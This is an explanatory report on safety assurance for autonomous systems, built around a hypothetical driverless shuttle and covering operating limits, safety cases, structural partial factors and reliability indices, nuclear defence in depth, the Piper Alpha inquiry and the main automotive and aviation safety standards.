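# Safety assurance standards for autonomous software systems and their operating limits

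## Autonomous software, operating limits and safety cases: the basic ideas

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough for a stated use, both before it enters service and throughout its operation. Engineers have long done this for bridges, chemical plants and aircraft, and they now have to do it for autonomous software, which chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

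Driverless taxis, such as Waymo's in San Francisco, are the best-known example. Their software does all the steering, braking and signalling. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A drone can also fly a planned inspection along a power line, holding its course against the wind while its operator only watches.

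The ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the Japanese island of Shodoshima, through water crowded with ships and reefs. The Japanese government inspected it twice, at the design stage and before certifying it as an autonomous vessel, and it entered service on 11 December 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). A certified ship may not use all its autonomous functions straight away. The ferry's operator told Science Japan that it aimed to make full use of them once the crew knew the system better.

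The computer-work example is Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI model writes code and runs commands. It used to ask the user to approve each command. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Under the new default, a separate automated check, called a classifier, lets safe commands through and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

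An autonomous system may still have a person overseeing it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, allows a remote operator to tell a vehicle to stop, or to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but not to drive it. Under the framework described in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body, the master remains in overall charge of an autonomous ship even when not on board.

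So the test is whether a person approves each action, but people can approve actions without checking them properly. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of the tool's requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic sells the tool and had reason to like that result, but the result still suggests that routine approval is a weak safeguard.

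### An imaginary shuttle

A driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a fixed 6 km route can illustrate the ideas below. In rain, it detects obstacles reliably at 30 m. It starts braking half a second after detecting an obstacle, then slows at 2 m/s², or about 7 km/h every second. This is gentle braking, since a car driver braking hard on a dry road slows three or four times as fast.

The shuttle is hypothetical, and all four numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. The European Commission does have a category for this kind of service, called "hub-to-hub" transport, which follows a predefined route with a fixed start and end.

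Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h, when a fallen branch comes into range 30 m ahead. It travels 4 m before the brakes act. It then takes four seconds to stop, at an average speed of 4 m/s, which adds 16 m. The total stopping distance is 20 m, which is within the 30 m available.

The 10 m left over is a *safety margin*, the deliberate gap between what engineers expect a system to face and what it can withstand. It allows for a road that is slicker than assumed or detection that is a little late.

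### Hazards, faults and failures

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The shuttle is in a hazardous state when it is moving too fast to stop within its detection range, even if the road is empty. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A frequent bump at walking pace and a rare collision at full speed may carry similar risk, and a safety engineer has to consider both.

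A *fault* is a defect in a system, and a *failure* is the event in which the system stops doing what its makers intended. If a programmer enters the wrong speed limit for one bend, the fault exists immediately, but the failure occurs when the shuttle takes the bend too fast, perhaps months later. The European Commission similarly defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested.

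Faults are harder to find in the shuttle's obstacle detector because it is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers give it many labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so when the detector misses one, there is no faulty line of code to find.

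The regulation and ordinary engineering usage can differ on whether a missed pedestrian involves a fault. The European Commission classes missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse under "operational safety", and describes these as hazards "without system faults". On that usage, a detector that works exactly as built and still misses someone in fog is not faulty. A broader term is more useful for anyone asking what could have prevented the accident. A *design fault* is a defect in the requirements, design, code, training data or stated limits that was present before the failure. Too few foggy images in the training data would count, as would a document that allowed the shuttle to operate in fog.

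### Why software does not wear out

Many safety engineering methods were developed in chemical plants and oil refineries, where, according to a Gresham College lecture, pipes corroded and fractured. Such parts fail through age and wear. An engineer can test a thousand valves, count how many fail in a year, and install a spare.

Software fails differently from hardware because it has nothing to corrode. The safety consultancy Risktec writes in *An introduction to safety-critical software* that hardwired safety systems fail mostly at random, from age or wear, while software-based ones fail mostly through systematic errors, which are mistakes built into the system. Holloway (2015), of NASA, wrote in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* that software does not handle a sequence of inputs properly one day and then mishandle the identical sequence, in the identical environment, the next.

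Spare copies therefore help much less. If the shuttle carries two computers running the same program, the second protects passengers when the first burns out. It doesn't protect them from a programming error, because both computers make the same mistake at the same moment. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a standby database, which guards against a broken machine but also copies any corrupted data from the main one.

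Holloway added that the rule may hold strictly only for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Much autonomous software is not deterministic. It may use random numbers or depend on which of two sensor readings arrives first, so the same drive can turn out differently on two days. Even then, the design fixes the range of things the software can do, and that range already included the bad outcome.

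The computer running the software does age, and a failing memory chip can corrupt a correct program. That is a hardware failure, although a design with no protection against it is also faulty. The world can change too. If the council moves a bus stop on the shuttle's route, the software stays the same, but an assumption behind it becomes false.

In each of these cases, if the software is at fault, the investigator traces the fault to something already present in the design, the data or the assumptions about use. Because such faults can go unnoticed until conditions change, a year of faultless running in dry weather does not show that the software is safe in rain.

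Researchers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. Some hold that failures of autonomous software are mainly design faults that better work would have caught. Others hold that many are *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour of the whole system that arises from interactions and that nobody specified in any part or could have predicted.

### Operating limits and the operational design domain

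A manufacturer can hope to show that a vehicle is safe on certain roads, in certain weather and below a certain speed, but not that it is safe everywhere. *Operating limits* are the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to run.

For automated driving systems (ADS), the written set of limits is the *operational design domain*, or ODD. The European Commission defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". The Commission lists some kinds of conditions, namely the surroundings and weather, the geography, the time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The list is deliberately open, so whoever writes an ODD has to decide what else belongs in it, with some help from published classification schemes.

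The words "specifically designed" tie the ODD to what the engineers built for, regardless of what the operator might want. The Commission also defines the driving system as hardware and software that can do the whole driving task *in a specific ODD*. An approval therefore covers the software and its limits together. If the shuttle moves to a hillier town, the old evidence may no longer apply, even though the code hasn't changed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the definitions of ODD, fault and failure unchanged.

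Other industries have operating limits too, and the designer does not always set them. Most commercial drones in the United States must stay within sight of a pilot or observer unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. The regulator sets this limit, and it applies however well a drone could fly on its own. A new rule, Part 108, would make regular long-distance flights possible. It was still under federal review on 3 December, when Ryan (2026) wrote *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

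The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) rates Japan's four certified vessels at "Level 4", a car-industry term for operation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The foundation borrowed the car industry's definition because the IMO was still discussing one for ships. In another project, four companies plan to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier unmanned only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026).

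The idea of operating limits is hardest to apply to computer work. A coding tool has no route or weather, so Anthropic defines limits by type of action instead.

### The safety case

Written limits are only a promise until someone shows that the system is safe inside them. The usual vehicle for showing it is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) has a very similar definition, for an American standard on autonomous products, and breaks the case into claims, argument and evidence. For one small piece of the shuttle's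 safety, those parts could look like this:

- Claim: in rain, at 8 m/s or less, the shuttle stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle on its route.
- Argument: it detects the obstacle at 30 m and needs 20 m to stop.
- Evidence: records of detection tests in rain, measured reaction times, and braking tests on the wet route.

A folder of test results can show that the brakes work, but it lacks the middle line, which explains why that makes the shuttle safe. With that line written down, a reviewer can look for specific weaknesses. They might ask what level of reliability "reliably" means, what happens if the obstacle is a cyclist riding towards the shuttle, so that the gap closes from both ends, or whether the brakes still manage 2 m/s² on the steepest stretch when it is covered in wet leaves. Each of these is a *defeater*, a specific reason for doubting a claim. Whoever writes the case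 has to answer it with more evidence or narrow the claim. A full safety case contains many such pieces, and engineers often draw the larger ones as diagrams.

Safety cases particularly suit *goal-based* standards, which specify what must be shown and leave the means open. *Prescriptive* standards instead specify what to build or do. For example, the American rule about keeping a drone in sight is prescriptive. It is easy to check, because the observer either can see the drone or cannot, but CSIS points out that it gets in the way after disasters, when the area in need of inspection may stretch for dozens of miles. The IMO's 2026 code on autonomous cargo ships is goal-based and aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The drafters of the UN's driverless-vehicle rules also leaned towards this style, relying more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring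 in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Goal-based standards require someone competent to judge whether the argument in the safety case is sound.

### The steps of the work

For the shuttle, the work runs roughly in this order.

1. Choose the rules. Establish which laws and standards apply to a driverless passenger vehicle in the place where it will run.
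2. Write the limits. Set down the route, the top speed, the heaviest rain and whatever else the ODD needs.
3. Find the hazards. Work out which states of the shuttle could lead to harm, and turn the answers into requirements, including requirements on the learned obstacle detector.
4. Enforce the limits. Build a *runtime monitor*, a separate mechanism that checks during operation whether the shuttle is within its limits, and a *fallback*, the action it takes when it fails or leaves them. A vehicle's fallback aims for a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped state.
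5. Test. First state an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk that the shuttle must not exceed, and then gather evidence against it. The European Commission uses a human yardstick here: risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.
6. Argue. Assemble the safety case and let people who did not write it look for defeaters.
7. Monitor. Collect and report safety data after release, which is *in-service monitoring*. The UN rules make it compulsory, along with a data recorder in the vehicle, as UN News reported.
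8. Investigate. When something goes wrong, find out what was already there to cause it.

Real projects don't follow these steps in strict order. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the safety case begun while a system is still a concept, so that the argument can shape the design. The people writing step 6 should take part in step 2. Later steps can also send engineers back to earlier ones. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft UN rules, manufacturers were expected to investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to refine their account of the hazards. If the shuttle brakes late one wet morning, its engineers have to go back to step 3 even if nobody is hurt.

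## What bridge codes and other hazardous industries can and cannot supply

Civil engineers, nuclear designers and oil companies had to show that dangerous things were safe enough long before self-driving cars existed. Some of their methods suit the shuttle with little change. Others depend on facts about steel and concrete that have no counterpart in software, and an engineer who applies them to a program can get precise figures that mean very little.

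### How a structural design code works

Most European engineers design buildings and bridges to the Eurocodes, a set of common standards. The head code, EN 1990, is based on *limit states*, the boundaries beyond which a structure no longer performs as required. A beam breaks or a bridge overturns at an *ultimate* limit state, while at a *serviceability* limit state a floor stays intact but sags enough to crack the ceiling below. The engineer identifies the relevant limit states and shows that the structure will not exceed any of them.

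A beam under an office floor might carry a permanent load of 10 kN per metre of its length, from its own weight and the floor's, and a variable load of 8 kN/m from people and furniture. (One kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg.) These are *characteristic* loads, meaning that code writers have set them by an agreed statistical rule. The characteristic snow or wind load, for instance, is exceeded about once in fifty years.

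The engineer then multiplies each load by a *partial factor*, here 1.35 for the permanent load and 1.5 for the variable one:

1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 = 13.5 + 12 = 25.5 kN/m

The beam must be strong enough for 25.5 kN/m, although the two loads add up to only 18 kN/m. The variable load gets the larger factor because it is less certain. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete slab quite closely, but can't know how many people will stand on it.

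The engineer also lowers the assumed strength of the material, dividing its characteristic strength, which about 95% of samples would exceed, by another factor. For concrete this factor is usually 1.5, so the engineer treats a characteristic strength of 30 megapascals as 20. To check for sagging, the engineer normally uses the unfactored load of 18 kN/m, because a floor that sags is far less dangerous than one that breaks.

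The calculation also needs a *design working life*. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* defines this as the period for which people will use a structure with ordinary maintenance but no major repair. A longer life means the engineer has to assume a more severe storm or earthquake, because a rare event is more likely to happen in fifty years than in five. The Commission also lists a robustness requirement, under which an explosion, an impact or a human error must not cause damage disproportionate to the original event.

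How reliable a structure needs to be depends partly on what would happen if it fell down. Gulvanessian's (2008) presentation on EN 1990, the head code, lists likely loss of life, likely financial loss, public perception and the expense of reducing the risk among the factors to consider. A greenhouse belongs in the lowest consequence class. For structures in the highest class, EN 1990 recommends that an organisation other than the designer's check the design.

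All this assumes that qualified people design the building, that somebody supervises its construction, and that the owner uses it as the designers intended. If the owner fills the office with library shelving, the 8 kN/m figure no longer applies to the floor.

### The probability behind the factors

Code writers tune partial factors such as 1.35 and 1.5 so that structures reach a target level of reliability. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, describes partial factors and fuller probability calculations as alternative ways of dealing with uncertainty. The revised EN 1990 still relies mainly on partial factors, according to *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from UNI, the Italian standards body.

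To see the connection, let R be the load a beam can resist and S the load that it has to carry. Both vary. Two beams from the same factory differ slightly in strength, and two offices differ in how much paper their occupants keep. The beam fails if S is greater than R. If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, then the gap between them also follows one. The average gap is μR − μS, where μ stands for a mean, and its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²), where σ stands for a standard deviation. The *reliability index*, β, divides one by the other:

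β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

So β counts how many standard deviations separate the average gap from zero, where failure begins. Suppose that beams of one type can resist 37 kN/m on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the heaviest load in fifty years averages 18 kN/m, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures are made up for easy arithmetic:

β = (37 − 18) / √(4² + 3²) = 19 / 5 = 3.8

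*Reliability*, part of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, defines β more generally as −Φ⁻¹(Pf), where Pf is the probability of failure and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below any point. Equivalently, Pf = Φ(−β), so a β of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 7.2 in 100,000.

That is also EN 1990's target for ordinary buildings over fifty years. The JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes β = 4.2 for the most common design situation, or about 1 in 100,000, but for a single year. Over fifty years, this would allow a probability of roughly 50 in 100,000 if each year's risk were independent, about seven times as high as EN 1990's target, even though a β of 4.2 looks stricter than EN 1990's 3.8. Anyone who quotes a reliability target for a shuttle should therefore say whether it applies per hour, per year or per trip.

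The result also depends heavily on how well engineers know the spread of the loads. If the load in the example had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 3, with the same average and the same beam, β would drop to about 2.6 and the probability of failure would rise nearly 60-fold, to about 4 in 1,000.

The bigger limitation is that the JCSS's targets do not cover failures due to human error or ignorance. The committee relies on quality assurance, such as supervision of design and construction, to avoid gross errors, and its probabilities apply only if that quality assurance works. If an engineer misreads a drawing and makes a beam half as deep as it should be, the β of 3.8 calculated for the intended beam does not apply to the beam that was built.

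Software fails mainly through design mistakes, which a β calculation excludes. The calculation covers ordinary variation in materials and loads, which software largely lacks.

### What nuclear power added

Nuclear engineers needed a way to cope with mistakes and surprises that no factor would cover. They began by putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the public, including the metal cladding around the fuel, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) explains how this grew into *defence in depth*, a series of independent levels of protection in which each level takes over if the one before it fails.

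| Level | In a nuclear plant | A rough equivalent on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures through sound design and construction | Well-tested software and a modest top speed |
| 2 | Detect failures and regain control | Slow down when two sensors disagree |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | A separate emergency brake |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident, such as a melting core | After a collision, stay still to avoid dragging anyone |
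| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Call an ambulance and let its crew cut the power |

The levels help most when they fail independently. Suppose the shuttle's normal braking and its emergency brake each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If one in ten failures of the normal braking also disables the emergency brake, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Fog could cause such shared failures if both systems relied on the same cameras.

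The nuclear industry also developed the *design-basis accident*, an accident that designers specify in advance and must show the plant can control. In their calculations, they assume unfavourable starting conditions and also the single equipment failure that would most weaken the safety system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that a few justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, can stand in for an infinite number of possible events.

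That works only if the worst cases are bad enough. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, nuclear engineers paid much more attention to *cliff-edge effects*, in which a small change in a condition causes a sudden and severe change in the plant. In guidance from 2016, the IAEA gives the example of a flood that rises above the level assumed in the design, because it can disable many systems at once. Designers now have to show that there is enough margin before any such edge. For earthquakes, the usual practice in countries with low or medium seismic activity is to check that a shock about 50% stronger than the design earthquake would not damage the core.

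### What changed after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded in the compression module of Piper Alpha, an oil platform run by Occidental in the North Sea. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy minister's summary in Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control, and found that senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well.

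Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and Occidental had already lost a court case over some of them. But the inspectors gave too little attention to how the company managed safety as a whole. The opposition's spokesman, Frank Dobson, put much of the blame on the government, telling Parliament that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations and that ministers had ignored a 1980 committee's advice to set goals for safety offshore.

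Cullen's main recommendation, out of 106, was that each operator prepare a safety case for its installation. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations that set goals would replace most of the old ones, though Cullen expected some detailed rules would still be necessary.

Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, traces the idea to two accidents on land: the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 workers, and a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, two years later. These led to a European directive and then to British rules in 1984, which required chemical companies only to give the regulator certain information. Offshore operators had to go further and *demonstrate* that their arrangements were adequate. Barrell, who ran the new offshore safety division, argued that it would make no sense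 to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether to accept it.

Operators also had to reduce risk to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". This phrase from British law lets a company refuse a precaution only if it can prove that the cost, time and trouble would be out of proportion to the risk.

There is some evidence that this worked. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compared risk estimates before and after safety improvements at 13 installations. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. The regulations would have cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

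The 70% drop is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the operators' own calculations and counts improvements they had not yet finished. Three older installations account for 82% of the drop, and some of the work would have happened anyway. The HSE acknowledged much of this, though it was also evaluating its own regime. The individual cases are more convincing. After the HSE's questions, one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks were tolerable and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

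### What carries over to software

The loads in the beam calculation correspond to the shuttle's operating limits. Both record the designers' assumptions, and the safety argument fails once somebody exceeds them. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey of safety techniques, concludes that conventional engineering standards do not directly apply to the design of learning algorithms. It notes that industrial standards therefore restrict the conditions in which critical learned functions may operate.

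Operating limits are harder to write than load limits. A beam that can hold 25 kN/m can normally hold 15, so a test near the top of the range covers many lower loads. A shuttle that copes with heavy rain at noon may still fail in light rain at dusk, when low sun glares off the wet road. This also makes it harder to borrow the idea of design-basis accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that events can vary along many dimensions, and that for AI it may be difficult to list enough worst cases to cover them.

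Independent checking carries over to autonomous systems almost unchanged, because its purpose is to catch human mistakes. It also has the same weakness. Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, writes in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (2023) that formal checks are very unlikely to catch every mistake in a building's design. Lawrence puts more trust in teams with varied skills who question their own work and begin with simple models. The shuttle's engineers can work this way too. A short calculation gives a stopping distance of 20 m from 8 m/s, so if a detailed simulation gives 12 m, one of the two is wrong.

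Design life needs more care when applied to software, because a building mostly stays as built, whereas the shuttle's software may change every few weeks. After a change, the old test results count only if someone can show that the change doesn't affect them. The JCSS allows lower reliability targets for structures with a life of less than about ten years. Applying that allowance to software because each version is short-lived would be a mistake, since passengers face the risk from one version after another.

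Defence in depth is particularly useful where nobody fully understands a component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *guard*, their word for a simple and thoroughly checked runtime monitor, for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. They also discuss adding a second, independently developed system. This probably makes the whole safer, but how much safer is very hard to show, because the two systems may fail in the same situations.

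The safety case transfers well because it doesn't depend on any particular material or technology. Even the Eurocodes partly allow this approach, since an engineer may replace a detailed rule with another method after showing that the result is at least as safe.

### Why partial factors do not

A safety factor of 1.5 makes sense for the shuttle's brakes, because engineers can fit brakes 1.5 times as strong as the shuttle needs. It is hard to know what they should multiply for the obstacle detector, which has no load in that sense. They could test it in rain 1.5 times as heavy as expected, which may be worth doing, but they would learn little about whether it would detect a child in a dinosaur costume.

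Engineers base partial factors on measurements. They have decades of wind-speed records and have broken many samples of steel and concrete, so they can estimate the averages and spreads in the formula for β. Nobody has a comparable distribution for everything that could appear in front of a shuttle, and what appears there changes. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common would have had few of them in its training data.

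The factors also rely on small changes in load causing small changes in response. Within its elastic range, a beam bends about 1% further when the load on it rises by 1%, so engineers can test a few loads and infer how the beam will behave at the loads in between. Software output can change abruptly. If a program reports an obstacle whenever a score exceeds 0.5, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses its output. In a learned detector, a reflection or a sticker on a sign may be enough to cause such a change.

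A small change in conditions can also make a physical structure fail suddenly. Slender columns can buckle this way, and the nuclear industry rightly worries about such "cliff edges". Engineers can usually calculate the load at which a column will buckle and stay well below it, but nobody can usefully map all the conditions under which a learned detector will suddenly fail.

Researchers have tried to build safety reserves into training itself. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adapts two quantities from mechanics. A safety factor is the largest load a structure can survive divided by its design load, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. For machine learning, let h be a trained model and θ a possible mismatch between the training data and the world. R(h, θ) is the model's average loss, a measure of its error, and R\*(θ) is the lowest loss any model could achieve in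 the same conditions. The model is then trained to limit the worst value, across the possible mismatches, of either the ratio R(h, θ)/R\*(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − R\*(θ).

For example, suppose that the best possible detector would miss 2% of obstacles in rain and 10% in fog, while the shuttle's detector misses 3% and 12%. Rain gives the worst ratio, at 1.5, and fog gives the worst difference, at two percentage points. Training against these worst cases can make the detector less fragile. But while a partial factor applies to each individual beam, this training controls only the average miss rate over conditions that the engineers thought to include, so it does not guarantee that the shuttle will detect the next pedestrian.

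### Where a safety margin still makes sense

Margins work for software when the quantity is physical, such as distance, time or speed, and a little more margin makes the system a little safer. The shuttle has 10 m to spare when it stops from 8 m/s, so it can detect an obstacle several metres late and still stop. Even if it detects the obstacle only 19 m away, one metre too late to stop, it will have slowed to 2 m/s when it hits.

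The spare 10 m does not protect against classification errors. If the detector classifies a person as a shadow, the shuttle may carry on at 8 m/s.

The detector's score comes from the same training that may have gone wrong, and the detector can give a high score to a mistake, so the gap between a score of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.5 is not a reliable safety margin. The engineers could lower the threshold to 0.2, and the shuttle would then miss fewer people but stop more often for plastic bags. That may be a good trade, but the shuttle would still miss a person who scores 0.01.

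A better approach, where possible, is to turn the classification problem into a distance problem. A laser rangefinder can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it. If the shuttle brakes for anything solid in its path, its safety depends less on telling a person from a shadow and more on a measurement to which engineers can add a margin. The rangefinder can fail too, and it will stop the shuttle for some harmless objects, but engineers can measure its range in rain.

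### Should software engineers copy civil engineers?

The strongest argument for copying building codes is their record. Lawrence credits them with practically eliminating collapses in most developed countries during the 20th century. Better materials and training surely helped too, but the codes seem to deserve some of the credit.

Aviation shows that strict engineering can work for software too. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check its software properly against the specification. The engineers used fairly ordinary methods, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive. The failures came from wrong safety requirements, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. But those checks depend on understanding how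 a program works, and engineers seldom understand how a learned component works.

Civil engineers also answer personally for their work. Warden writes in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* that American structural engineers physically stamp the plans they approve and are directly responsible if a building collapses because of the design. California began to require licences after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. Warden, who works in software, thinks it unacceptable that programmers can release code that kills hundreds of people without facing similar accountability.

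Warden also explains why the model is hard to copy. The United States has about two million software engineers, many of them self-taught, compared with some 200,000 civil engineers. Code can come from anywhere and often has no single owner. Software designs also change all the time, whereas builders agree on a skyscraper's design before they start. And an executive can overrule an engineer who objects to dangerous self-driving software, or replace the engineer with someone who won't object.

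Some of these difficulties hardly apply to the shuttle. It runs on a known 6 km route, a named company operates it, and an authority can forbid it to carry passengers. Warden himself suggests starting with transport and health, which already have strong regulators. The constant changes are still a difficulty, but they let a company correct a fault in every shuttle overnight, which nobody can do with a hundred bridges. The company can introduce a new fault just as quickly, so each change needs checking in proportion to the harm it could do.

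A further reason for caution is that civil engineering itself may be getting worse at safety. Lawrence reports that design errors are increasing and structural safety is deteriorating across the world. The evidence is confidential industry reports and legal claims, so outsiders can't check the size of the increase, but the explanations are plausible. Engineers now use construction methods that the codes do not fully cover, such as large timber buildings, and software that lets them jump straight to models too detailed to check. In 1968, a gas explosion at Ronan Point, a London tower block, exposed failings in a fairly new way of building with large panels, and the industry changed its design methods only afterwards.

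This matters because autonomous software is nearly always new in the way those buildings were. A code records what a profession has learned, often from failures, and the people who build driverless shuttles have had much less time to learn. But they may be able to learn faster. Lawrence notes that a mistake in a building can stay hidden for years until an exceptional storm or earthquake, so an engineer may repeat it many times and still have an impressive CV. A shuttle can record every late stop on the day it happens. For the industry to learn faster, companies would also have to share what they find, as aerospace companies do and structural engineers mostly don't.

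On balance, software engineers should copy the way civil engineers organise and check their work, but use partial factors only for the parts of a system whose physical behaviour changes smoothly. A civil engineer's authority to refuse is the hardest thing to copy. Warden would give each project a single owner, usually the lead engineer, who could veto decisions that affect safety, but admits that nothing would stop an executive from firing that person.

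The offshore industry has a partial answer that doesn't depend on licences. The regulator has to accept the safety case, so the final decision doesn't rest with an employee the company can dismiss. Barrell also describes a 1992 British law that made it unfair to dismiss offshore workers for carrying out their duties as safety representatives. A similar arrangement for the shuttle would give one named engineer the power to keep it in the depot, and would require the company to tell the regulator whenever a manager overruled that engineer.

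## Choosing the standards and laws that apply

The shuttle's engineers need to find out early which laws and standards a regulator will judge it against. Laws bind everyone they cover. Standards are documents that experts from companies and public bodies agree on, and following one is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Companies often follow them anyway, partly because a court may ask after an accident why they didn't.

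### Where to look

Starting with the law makes sense because it determines what kind of product the shuttle is and who is responsible for it. On a public road, the shuttle is a motor vehicle. If it only carries workers around a fenced factory site, laws on machinery and workplace safety are likely to matter more. The engineers also need to know whether the operator needs separate permission to carry passengers and who counts as the manufacturer, since the company that builds the shuttle may buy the driving software from another company.

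Laws and regulators often refer to standards. The engineers should read each standard's scope clause first. ISO 26262, for example, covers electrical and electronic systems inside production road vehicles. Suppose the council puts a radar on a pole to warn the shuttle of oncoming traffic at a blind bend. The radar isn't part of a vehicle, so IEC 61508, a general standard for any industry, is a better fit.

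Engineers should also check which edition of a standard they are using. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, refers to "ISO/PAS 21448", a provisional document from 2019 that ISO replaced with a full standard in 2022. The old version dealt mainly with driver assistance, so it would be the wrong document for a driverless shuttle.

### The main standards

| Standard | What it covers | Type | Status in December 2026 |
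|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | Mostly prescriptive | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronic systems in road vehicles | Mostly prescriptive | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing has malfunctioned | Mostly goal-based | Full standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Mostly goal-based | Provisional document, 2024 |
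| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Automated driving systems as a whole | Mostly goal-based | Technical specification, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products that no person supervises | Goal-based | Third edition, March 2023 |
| DO-178C | Software on board aircraft | Mostly prescriptive | Published 2011 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Mostly prescriptive | Draft |

The prescriptive standards in the table mostly govern how engineers work rather than what they build. For example, ISO 26262 specifies which analyses, reviews and tests the designers of a shuttle's brakes must carry out, but not how strong the brakes must be.

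IEC 61508 originated in industrial plants, where programmable controllers were replacing hard-wired safety circuits. It has four levels of rigour. At level 3, a continuously operating safety function must average fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years. New software has no failure records to support such a rate, so the standard instead lists development techniques and recommends them more strongly as the level rises.

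ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the engineers' work must be. The shuttle has no driver, so its engineers will often have to assume that nobody can prevent the harm, which raises the required rigour.

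That still doesn't cover a detector that works exactly as built but misses someone in fog. ISO 21448 covers this case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers issues specific to learned components, such as whether the training data include enough examples of fog. ISO/TS 5083 combines these concerns for a complete driving system. ISO uses the labels PAS and TS for documents in fields that are not ready for a full standard, so these two documents may change a good deal.

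UL 4600 is for products that must operate without a human supervisor. It centres on the safety case, the overall argument that a product is safe. It complements the ISO documents, because a company can follow every process they require and still have no such argument for its vehicle.

### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is the standard for much of the routine but expensive software checking that has served aviation well. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests. For the most critical software, they must also show that the tests exercise the code down to the individual conditions in each decision.

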